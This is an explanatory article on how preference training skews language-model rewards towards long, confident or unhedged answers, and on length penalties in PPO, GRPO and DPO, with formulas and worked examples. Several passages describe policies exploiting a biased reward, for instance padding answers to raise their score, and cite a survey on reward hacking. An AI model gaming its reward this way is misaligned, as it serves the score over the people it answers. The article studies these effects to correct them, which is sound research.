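# Counter-biased rewards: penalising language models for verbosity, hedging and other known habits

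## Why rewards are skewed against a model's habits

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune them on examples of good answers. In a further stage, preference training (often called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), developers train the models towards the answers that people, or other models acting as judges, pick as the better of two. This stage does much to make models useful, but it also leaves them with habits. Their answers can run too long, carry needless caveats, or sound more certain than the facts allow. Developers often respond by changing the reward, the number that training tries to raise, so that a habit no longer increases it or even lowers it. The simplest example is the length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer answers.

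### From comparisons to a trained policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, using a procedure that later work has largely kept. Labellers read a post with two candidate summaries and chose the better one. The researchers then fitted a reward model to those choices. A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. Finally, they trained the policy to write responses that score highly. The policy is the language model that writes the summaries, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

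The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, ties the choices to the scores. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it puts the probability that a rater picks y₁ at

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. Nothing in that loss refers to the reason for a choice. If the chosen responses tend to be longer, a score that rises with length lowers the loss, whatever the raters had in mind. More data need not help, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out: many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and a spurious feature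 can look just like a relevant one.

In the last step the policy maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The reference policy is the model before this stage, the KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it, and β, the KL coefficient, sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. Stiennon and colleagues use the KL term to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(r(x, y)/β). At β = 0.1, scoring just 0.2 higher than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by about 7, so a small bias in the reward can produce a large bias in the text.

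Best-of-N is one of four methods that recur in this literature. It samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. It is simple but takes N times as much compute at every use.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) changes the policy's weights. The policy writes a response, and the reward model scores the finished text. If the score is higher than the value function, a second network, predicted, PPO makes the response's tokens more likely. A clipping rule keeps each update small.

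GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) doesn't use a value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. A reward that is biased towards length therefore favours the longer responses in the group.

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. It rearranges the exact solution so that β · log(policy/reference policy) serves as an implicit reward, then trains the policy directly on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

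### Where the habits come from

Raters who struggle to judge a complex answer may take its length as a sign of thoroughness, even where a shorter one would be better, according to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards. The resulting bias in the data can be slight, as Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in two widely used datasets in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 75.7 for rejected ones, and 37.9 compared with 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. Yet a model trained on these comparisons with plain DPO wrote answers twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data, and the lower the researchers set β, the longer the answers grew. *Length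 Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO lengthened other models' outputs by a smaller amount, 10% to 40%.

Some of the growth in length bias happens in the reward model, before the policy is trained. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then compared each edited version with its original. When the edit made the summary longer, other labelers preferred it 88.6% of the time and the larger reward model 89.2%. When the edit made the summary shorter, labelers still preferred it 76.2% of the time but the reward model only 66.0%, so the reward model undervalued improvements that shortened a summary.

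*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect by using a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) increased while the rest stayed roughly fixed. A second rewrite reversed the change, so that both versions in a pair had passed through the same process. Four reward models scored the wordier version higher in 60.1% of pairs. Across all five features, the models' preferences differed from those of the majority of three human judges 39.4% of the time. The average correlation between a feature and the preference was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so on these pairs the reward model tended to favour features that people tended to mark down. The samples are small (100 pairs per feature for the human judgements, all single-turn and in English), and the padding is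 artificial. Part of the bias plausibly comes from the training data. Where only one of two answers used lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and where only one used jargon, 54.4%.

Replacing the human raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested language models as judges and found that their judgments also differed from people's, most of all on length and vagueness. Wang and colleagues describe the same bias in process reward models, which score a chain of reasoning step by step and give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is unchanged.

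*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human annotators disfavoured hedging, the wording that marks uncertainty or limits a claim. The study counted weakeners (such as "perhaps") and strengtheners (such as "definitely") in chosen and rejected answers. Annotators preferred plain statements to hedged ones, but they did not favour added certainty, as strengtheners were slightly more common in the rejected answers. After RLHF, models used more strengtheners than weakeners, the reverse of the pattern before it. Reward models also lean towards confidence, and all those tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) scored answers with high stated confidence above those with low.

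AI judges may also favour assertive answers, though some of the evidence is ambiguous. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a benchmark of how models grade job-interview answers, a small Llama model gave a score of 1 to a candidate who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow". The paper attributes the score to the tentative "I try to", but the judge's stated reason was a lack of detail, and the answer does lack detail. Human readers are poorly placed to correct a preference for assertive answers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied too heavily on confidently worded answers in every language tested. The experiment measured reliance, not preference, but a rater who trusts a confident error is unlikely to mark it down.

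If raters dislike hedging, the excess caveats must come from somewhere else, such as safety rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, included a rule against giving medical advice, with the instruction to suggest a doctor instead. A policy trained on such a rule earns reward for the referral, and a reward model that applies the rule too broadly will also reward referrals nobody needed. Rewards may also favour vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may want a cautious answer in a safety-critical field and dislike the same caution in casual conversation. A single score fitted to comparisons from both settings can easily reward caution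 by the wrong amount in each.

### The part of the link that is real

Longer answers are often better. When Stiennon and colleagues moved from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles, their larger feedback-trained model's summaries averaged 175 characters, and each additional 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.87 on a seven-point quality scale. For the reference summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the same increase was associated with a gain of 0.14. Extra length helps a very short text much more than one that already covers the main points.

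Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested length alone as a reward. They trained a policy with PPO, setting the reward to the number of words divided by 100, and scored its responses with a strong separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. That score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept climbing. A penalty on repetition reduced the fall. The score rose reliably only when the reward also required relevance to the question, and most consistently when closed-ended questions, such as how many films are in a series, had their own reward that ignored length. The scoring model was trained on AI feedback and may share the usual bias towards long answers. The early rise is therefore weaker evidence than the later fall, which happened despite any such bias.

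The reward model's bias towards longer answers is therefore partly justified and partly spurious, so anyone who corrects it has to decide how much of it to remove.

### Neutral corrections and counter-biases

A neutral correction removes the reward's dependence on a feature such as length. A counter-bias deliberately skews the reward against a habit the policy is known to have, such as verbosity. Both may subtract λ points for every 100 tokens, where λ is the penalty coefficient, but only a counter-bias makes the corrected reward favour the shorter of two equally good responses.

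In this example, responses A and B answer the same prompt in 100 and 300 tokens, and the content of each is worth 2.0 points. The reward model adds 0.5 points per 100 tokens for length alone. The last column shows what happens if B's extra text includes something useful, worth another 0.4 points.

| Reward | A (100 tokens) | B (300 tokens), padding only | B (300 tokens), partly useful |
|---|---|---|---|
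| Uncorrected | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Neutral correction, λ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Counter-bias, λ = 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Without a correction, the padded answer wins by a full point. With the neutral correction, padding earns nothing, and a longer answer scores higher only if it adds something useful. With the counter-bias, the short answer wins in both cases, even when the longer answer is better because of what it adds.

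That last cell is the standing objection to counter-biases, but neutrality has two problems of its own. First, a neutral reward doesn't push the policy away from its existing habits. If the reference policy already writes too long, the KL term holds the policy near its old length unless the reward penalises length. Second, nobody knows the right λ in advance. The table gives it as 0.5, but in practice someone has to estimate it from a particular set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues approximate the reward as a weighted sum of features over a fixed set of test responses and subtract the length term, which brings the reward's linear reliance on length to exactly zero on that set. A policy trained against the corrected reward then writes different responses, on which the reliance is generally no longer zero. A correction can thus be neutral when the developer measures it and skewed, in either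 direction, by the end of training. In their own training experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used a cruder correction, a fixed penalty of 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens.

### Early corrections

The first corrections for length were neutral, and they adjusted the measurement rather than the reward. To limit the influence of length, Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Their trained models still tended to write longer summaries within the task's limit, because labelers liked them. To estimate how much this inflated the results, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from each model's identity and the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. They then set that logarithm to zero, as if both summaries were equally long. The preference for the models' summaries over the human-written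 ones dropped by about 5 percentage points, and labelers would still have chosen the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length accounted for roughly a third of that model's advantage over one trained on examples alone.

In 2021, OpenAI's project on summarising whole books asked labellers to correct for length themselves. The instructions in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* told them to imagine that a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens and a 200-token summary a budget of 200, and to choose the one that made better use of its budget. Length had no significant effect on judged quality in that project.

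DeepMind trained Sparrow (2022) with an explicit penalty for length. The researchers used an older relative of PPO and a reward that added the preference score to the average score for rule-following, then subtracted βT + γ. Here β is the length coefficient, T is the number of tokens in the reply, and γ is a large penalty applied only to badly formatted replies. The KL term had a separate weight of 0.2. The researchers describe the length term as a small per-token penalty to encourage concise responses, and say only that β is far below 1. The formula doesn't tie this penalty to the preference model's bias towards longer replies, so the formula alone can't show whether the penalty undercorrected or overcorrected for that bias.

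## How a penalty changes what the policy writes

In simple cases, the exact solution of KL-regularised training shows how a penalty changes the length of the policy's answers and how large a counter-bias must be to overcome an existing habit.

### Equal rewards keep the old odds

For a fixed prompt, let π₀ be the reference policy and define a new distribution over responses y:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

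where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the training objective for any policy π can take this form:

average of r under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with Lagrange multipliers, and describes such training as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward.

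Comparing two responses makes Z drop out:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Suppose the reference policy writes a padded version of an answer four times as often as a concise one. If both versions get the same reward, the trained policy keeps that ratio. Making them equally likely requires a counter-bias of β · log 4 in favour of the concise version, or about 1.4 points at β = 1.

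*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If a reward does not score length, and what it does score is unrelated to length, it provides no evidence about length, so the distribution of lengths stays the same as in the prior.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that the lengths of the reference policy's responses to one prompt follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. Suppose also that the reward changes by c points per token, and that the quality of the content is unrelated to length. The probability of length L under the trained policy is then proportional to

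exp(−(L − m)²/2s²) · exp(cL/β).

Completing the square turns this into another Gaussian with the same spread and a new mean:

new mean = m + c · s²/β.

The same result follows from weighing reward against KL. Moving the mean by d tokens changes the reward by c · d and adds a KL penalty of β · d²/2s². The reward minus this KL penalty is greatest at d = c · s²/β.

Suppose the reference policy's responses have a mean length of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 80, β = 1, and the reward model has learned to give an extra 0.5 points per 100 tokens. Then c = 0.005 and s² = 6,400, so the mean rises by 32 tokens to 332. A penalty of λ points per 100 tokens reduces c by λ/100. The table also gives the results at β = 0.5.

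| λ per 100 tokens | Net reward per 100 tokens | Mean length, β = 1 | Mean length, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 332 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.81 | −0.31 | 280 | 260 |
| 1.5 | −1.00 | 236 | 172 |

The neutral penalty, 0.5, doesn't depend on β. It cancels the learned preference and returns the policy to 300 tokens. Getting below 300 takes an extra amount that does depend on β. For a target length T, and with both λ and the learned preference a measured per token,

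λ = a + β · (m − T)/s².

To reach a target of 280 tokens, the penalty must exceed the neutral 0.5 points per 100 tokens by 0.31 at β = 1, but by only 0.16 at β = 0.5.

The variance in these formulas is the variance among responses to the same prompt. If the answers to a short factual question vary in length with a standard deviation of only 20 tokens, the learned preference lengthens them by only 2 tokens. A penalty also has little effect on their length, because the reference policy produces few shorter answers to favour.

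### Features that move with length

A penalty on length also shifts every feature that is correlated with length. In Lamparth and colleagues' Gaussian example, a reward on one feature shifts the mean of another by the reward coefficient times the covariance of the two features, divided by β.

Suppose the number of hedges per answer has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with length. The covariance is then 0.5 × 80 × 2 = 80. Without a penalty, the preference for length adds 0.005 × 80 = 0.4 hedges per answer. Setting λ = 0.81 removes about 0.65 hedges, leaving 0.25 fewer than under the reference policy, even though hedging itself is not penalised. Whether that is an improvement depends on which hedges disappear, and the penalty doesn't distinguish reflexive disclaimers from real doubts. Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with a length penalty and observed a related shift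 towards higher stated confidence.

Penalising hedges also shortens answers. In the same example, with β = 1, a penalty of 0.1 points per hedge cuts the average answer by 0.4 hedges and 8 tokens.

A penalty can remove useful content in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues calculate what happens to a feature that people value when a correction removes the reward's preference for length. The correction reduces the feature if it rises with length in the reference policy's responses, and increases it if it falls with length. In the harmful case, a half-strength correction does half the damage, and no strength does any good. That last result depends partly on the linear set-up, in which more of the valued feature is always better by the same amount. The dependence on the reference policy is more general. Two models trained with the same reward and the same λ can show different side effects because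 their longer answers contain different things.

### Why the scale of the reward matters

The reward enters the solution only through r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The ranking of the responses stays the same, but the policy changes.

Suppose a developer replaces the reward model in the example with one that ranks every pair of responses identically but spaces its scores twice as far apart. Its learned preference for length is now 1.0 point per 100 tokens, and without a penalty the mean length rises to 364 tokens. The old penalty of 0.81 brings the mean down to 312 tokens, compared with 280 under the original reward model, so responses are still longer than the reference policy's. A benchmark that checks only which response scores higher gives both reward models the same result. Such differences in scale arise easily, because a Bradley–Terry model needs wider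 gaps between scores to fit more consistent choices. A value of λ from one project therefore means little in another unless the developer also knows the scale of the rewards and β.

Removing a length term from the reward usually reduces the reward's overall size, but Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which it grows. The reward puts a weight of 0.5 on length and 1 on each of two other features, whose correlations with length are −0.6 and −0.4. The length term partly cancels the other two, so removing it raises the mean square of the reward from 1.25 to 2. To separate the effect of this change in size from a shift between features, they suggest rescaling the corrected reward to its original size and comparing the policies again.

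Many PPO systems rescale rewards throughout training by subtracting each batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average has practically no effect on the optimum. Lamparth and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the effective KL coefficient by that standard deviation. If a batch's rewards have a standard deviation of 2, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.2. The spread of rewards changes during training, so the effect of a fixed λ changes too.

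### How GRPO changes the force of λ

GRPO rescales rewards separately within each prompt's group of responses. A response with reward Rᵢ gets an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training promotes or suppresses it:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, subtracting the mean leaves the objective as it was, apart from a constant that the learning rate can absorb. Dividing by σ changes the objective. In the Gaussian example with large groups, the division multiplies the effective KL coefficient by σ, which differs from prompt to prompt.

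The penalty has the strongest effect on prompts where the responses are most alike in quality. With λ = 0.81 and β = 1, as before, if the quality of the content varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, independently of length, σ is about 1.03 and the mean length settles at 281 tokens. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, σ is about 0.32 and the mean length settles at 238 tokens.

In the extreme case, where the responses differ only in length, σ is proportional to the size of the net reward for length. That size therefore cancels out of the advantage, leaving only the sign. Any net penalty moves the mean length to 220 tokens, and any net bonus moves it to 380. With a learned preference of 0.5, raising λ from 0.49 to 0.51 would shorten the average answer by 160 tokens, and raising it further would have no effect. In practice, noise in the scores and a small constant that implementations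 add to σ make the change more gradual.

The same cancellation occurs in trained models with other rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave language-model agents a small extra reward for prediction and varied its weight over a tenfold range. The advantages peaked at 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and training collapsed at every weight. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that with only two responses in a group, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. In larger groups, normalisation moved the point where training settled by up to 0.19 for a reward that encouraged varied answers, and no simple formula gives the size of the change.

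Groups whose answers differ only in length are common in reasoning tasks, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. The usual penalised reward, as given in *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a coefficient times a measure of length. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, 44% of groups of eight answers would be entirely right or entirely wrong. Without a penalty, such groups contribute nothing to training. When every answer is penalised for length, length alone determines the advantages in these groups, and dividing by σ magnifies even a slight penalty.

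Dropping the division would restore the meaning of λ, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved training when a reward model supplied noisy scores, because the division magnifies noise among responses of similar quality. Dropping it made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. The model produced the correct format 76% of the time when trained with standard GRPO, and never when trained with GRPO without the division.

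*GDPO* instead normalises each reward separately and then adds them, which raised correct formatting to 81% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%. If this method were applied to a length penalty, λ would still set the penalty's strength when all the answers are equally good, but a neutral correction would be harder to define. In the Gaussian example, the weight on normalised length that cancels the learned preference is 0.4 divided by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores. That weight is 0.8 on a prompt where the standard deviation is 0.5 points and 0.2 where it is 2, so no single weight is neutral on both.

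When a length penalty makes GRPO discourage a correct answer, some criticism concerns the subtraction of the mean, but the size of the penalty is the more basic problem. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three of six answers are correct, and a length penalty cuts their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer loses four-fifths of its reward and its advantage drops from 1 to −0.17, so the update pushes against it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) adds that when 15 of 16 answers are correct, some correct answers may receive negative advantages, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. However, subtracting the mean doesn't alter the objective, and the wrong answers in the *DRPO* example still have much lower advantages than the correct ones.

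### What the Gaussian picture leaves out

Real response lengths can't be negative and often have a long upper tail. For any distribution, a small change in c changes the mean at a rate equal to the current variance divided by β, by a standard result that Dymetman restates. A Gaussian's variance stays constant, but a skewed distribution's variance usually shrinks as answers get shorter, so each further increase in λ shortens them by less. With a gamma distribution, a common skewed curve, of the same mean and standard deviation, the four penalties in the table give mean lengths of about 336, 300, 281 and 247 tokens at β = 1. The Gaussian gives 236 tokens for the strongest penalty, which overstates the cut.

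The difference is more serious for long answers. At β = 0.1 and without a penalty, the Gaussian formula predicts 620 tokens. With the gamma distribution, the objective has no maximum because the reward for extra length outweighs the falling probability of long answers, so only the limit on response length stops answers from growing. Dymetman's condition for a solution is that the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is finite. A length limit guarantees this, but the solution may then consist largely of answers close to the limit.

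The reward may not be linear in length either. When Lamparth and colleagues add a term that rises with the square of the penalised feature, the policy's spread along that feature widens and a given correction moves the mean further. With a squared-term coefficient of 0.4 and β = 4, in units where the feature's standard deviation is 1, the correction moves the mean 25% further than it would under a linear reward.

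Training also may not reach the optimum, and the algorithm can itself affect length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) notes that GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by the response's length in tokens. A long wrong answer is therefore discouraged less per token than a short one. In one small model trained this way, wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones. The formula for the optimum contains only the reward, β and the reference policy, so it leaves out these effects.

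Finally, the calculation predicts the average length of answers but not what the shorter ones omit. The exact solution changes the probabilities of responses that the reference policy could already write, without editing out their padding. Some short responses are concise and complete, while others skip part of the question. The length penalty raises the odds of both, but a reward that also measures completeness can distinguish between them.

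## Length penalties added to the reward

The worked example subtracted the same amount from the reward for every token. Many penalties instead start at a threshold, stop growing at a cap, depend on how long the other answers in the group are, or apply only to correct answers. These variations matter because a penalty changes the policy only by changing the differences in reward between responses.

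### What each shape does

The table shows how six illustrative penalties change the reward for a correct answer at three lengths and for one long wrong answer. Without a penalty, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. L is the length in tokens. The group-relative row assumes that the group's answers range from 500 to 8,000 tokens.

| Penalty | Formula | 500, correct | 3,000, correct | 8,000, correct | 8,000, wrong |
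|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.005 · L/100 | −0.025 | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Threshold | −0.005 · (L − 2,000)/100 above 2,000 tokens, otherwise 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Capped | linear, but never below −0.2 | −0.025 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Multiplicative | reward × (1 − 0.005 · L/100) | −0.025 | −0.15 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Group-relative | 0.4 · [0.5 − (L − shortest)/(longest − shortest)] | +0.20 | +0.07 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
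| Correct answers only | linear if correct, otherwise 0 | −0.025 | −0.15 | −0.40 | 0 |

A linear penalty is the same for every token, however long the answer is. Cutting a 500-token answer to 400 raises the reward as much as cutting an 8,000-token answer to 7,900, although the short answer probably contains less unnecessary text. A penalty with a 2,000-token threshold applies only to answers above that length, so shortening the 500-token answer doesn't raise the reward.

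A cap has the opposite weakness. The linear penalty reaches the cap of 0.2 at 4,000 tokens, so trimming an answer from 8,000 tokens to 5,000 earns nothing. But the cap also keeps the reward for every correct answer well above the reward for any wrong one. Without it, a correct answer of 20,000 tokens would lose its whole reward.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the multiplicative penalty is the same as a linear penalty applied only to correct answers. It works poorly with scores from a reward model, because a response that scores 2 loses twice as much as an equally long one that scores 1, and a response that scores −1 gains from being long (multiplying −1 by 0.6 gives −0.6). The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score would leave the preferences unchanged but alter every multiplicative penalty.

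### Penalties in PPO, 2023

An early test of several corrections side by side came from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: WebGPT (long answers to open questions, judged by people), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). Their length penalty replaced the reward R with

R + (1 − L/N) · σ,

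where N is a length they did not want answers to exceed and σ is a running average of the standard deviation of the batch's rewards. Every response gets the same σ, so in effect this is a linear penalty of σ/N per token, and nothing special happens at N. Tying the price to σ keeps it in proportion to the scale of the reward model's scores.

They also tried tripling the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, rescaling rewards by their running mean and standard deviation, and replacing overlong outputs with other samples so that PPO never reinforced the overlong ones. The table gives the average output length in tokens and how often simulated judges preferred the model's answers to those of standard PPO. A dash marks runs in which the reward did not rise.

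| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| KL coefficient tripled | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rewards rescaled | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long outputs left out | 127, 48% | – | – |

The length penalty worked on one of three datasets, RLCD. Answers there grew by 13 tokens instead of 35 and kept about three-quarters of the gain in reward, but the language models used as judges preferred the answers from standard PPO. Variants such as a fixed deduction beyond a threshold failed to converge in similar ways, and stricter versions generally gave worse results. The judges may themselves favour longer answers, which could explain part of their preference for standard PPO.

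Raising the KL coefficient did not reliably control length. In the Gaussian example, tripling β cuts the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT the growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, on Stack it hardly changed, and on RLCD answers were slightly longer than under standard PPO. The RLCD model trained with a length penalty reached the same reward of 5.2 as the model with the higher KL coefficient, with 25 fewer tokens.

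The penalty may have failed so often because, when nearly all the available reward comes from length, penalising length leaves PPO little to learn. Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs into 20-token bands and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. Gains within bands made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few bands held many outputs from both models, but it was still only 15% in the run with the higher KL coefficient, where the two models' output lengths overlapped more. A lack of reward from sources other than length can't be the whole explanation, because training also failed on Stack, where more than half the gain did not come from moving to longer answers.

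Another of their experiments suggests that not all added length is waste. They replaced the reward model with the reward 1 − |L/T − 1|, which peaks when the answer's length L equals a target length T. With targets of 156, 250 and 120 tokens on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, judges preferred the results to the starting model's answers 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for standard PPO. The judges' liking for longer answers doesn't fully explain this. On WebGPT the length-trained answers averaged 118 tokens, while the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and was preferred only 48% of the time. Removing the KL term cut the length-trained policy's preference rate on WebGPT and RLCD to 53% and 51%, so the pressure towards longer answers seems to have helped only while the policy stayed close to the starting model.

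The best result came from changing the data instead of the reward formula. The researchers dropped comparisons until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, then trained a new reward model. On Stack, PPO against that model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and judges preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, and on RLCD the reward's correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

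### The counterpart in DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty. Park and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the objective that DPO starts from and repeated the derivation. With λ now the penalty per token and |y| the length of a response, the policy maximises

average of [r(x, y) − λ|y|] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The exact solution π makes the probability of a response proportional to π₀(y) · exp((r(y) − λ|y|)/β), where π₀ is again the reference policy. Solving for the reward gives

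r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + λ|y| + β log Z.

Here r stands for whatever drove the raters' choices, including any taste for length. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss for a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ makes Z cancel:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] + λ(|y₊| − |y₋|)).

The λ term penalises length, even though its plus sign makes it look like a bonus for long winners. It doesn't depend on the policy, so training cannot raise it. It accounts in advance for part of the raters' choice. Suppose λ = 0.01 and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The term equals 1, so before the policy has changed, the loss already gives the chosen response a 73% probability of being preferred. This gives the pair's gradient a weight of 0.27, instead of 0.5 under plain DPO. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The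 policy therefore learns less from pairs where length might explain the choice than from pairs where raters chose the shorter response. A minus sign would reverse these weights and lengthen the answers.

The correction is neutral if λ equals the number of points per token by which raters favour length, and it becomes a counter-bias if λ is larger. The right value depends heavily on the data. Park and colleagues, in their main comparison of win rates, set λ to 0.005 and 0.01 per token on Anthropic's dialogues, but to 0.2 and 0.5 on the much shorter Reddit summaries. At 0.5, a chosen summary that is 10 tokens longer than its rival starts training with a weight of 0.7%, and one that is 10 tokens shorter starts with 99.3%. Gaps of this size are common because lengths in that dataset have a standard deviation of about 13 tokens, so early training must draw mostly on the pairs in which the shorter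 summary won.

The experiments used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and GPT-4 compared 256 sampled answers with the datasets' preferred ones. The penalty shortened answers considerably. Win rates rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so keeping similar win rates with shorter ones is a better result than it looks.

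Models trained with plain DPO also write shorter answers when β, the KL coefficient, is high, so comparing them with length-penalised models is more informative at equal length. Park and colleagues matched the average length of their β = 0.5 runs by combining a lower β with a length penalty, and the penalised models' win rates were close to 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries. The penalised models had also moved further from the reference policy. A high β restricts every kind of change, while a length penalty lets the policy change in ways other than length.

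The penalty also changed how training progressed. In a dialogue run with β = 0.1, plain DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, length barely grew at first and the win rate improved steadily. After two epochs, the penalised model had a higher win rate than plain DPO, its answers were little more than half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large.

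Unlike PPO's length penalty, DPO's acts only on the responses in the dataset, which is a weakness. Park and colleagues computed the implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), both for those responses and for answers that the trained policies wrote. On the dataset, the reward had little or no correlation with length, and a negative correlation under strong penalties. On the policies' own answers, it was biased by length, which explained 30% to 46% of its variance, even for penalised models.

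### Penalties on reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often over thousands of tokens. Their usual reward, for correctness, has no bias towards length to cancel, so any length penalty is a counter-bias. The penalty is mainly meant to save computation, but it can reduce accuracy. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes responses that grew sharply during training while performance improved. The team added a length reward because long traces take a lot of computation and readers often dislike them.

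That reward depends on where each response falls in its group. Each response first gets a score

s = 0.5 − (L − shortest)/(longest − shortest),

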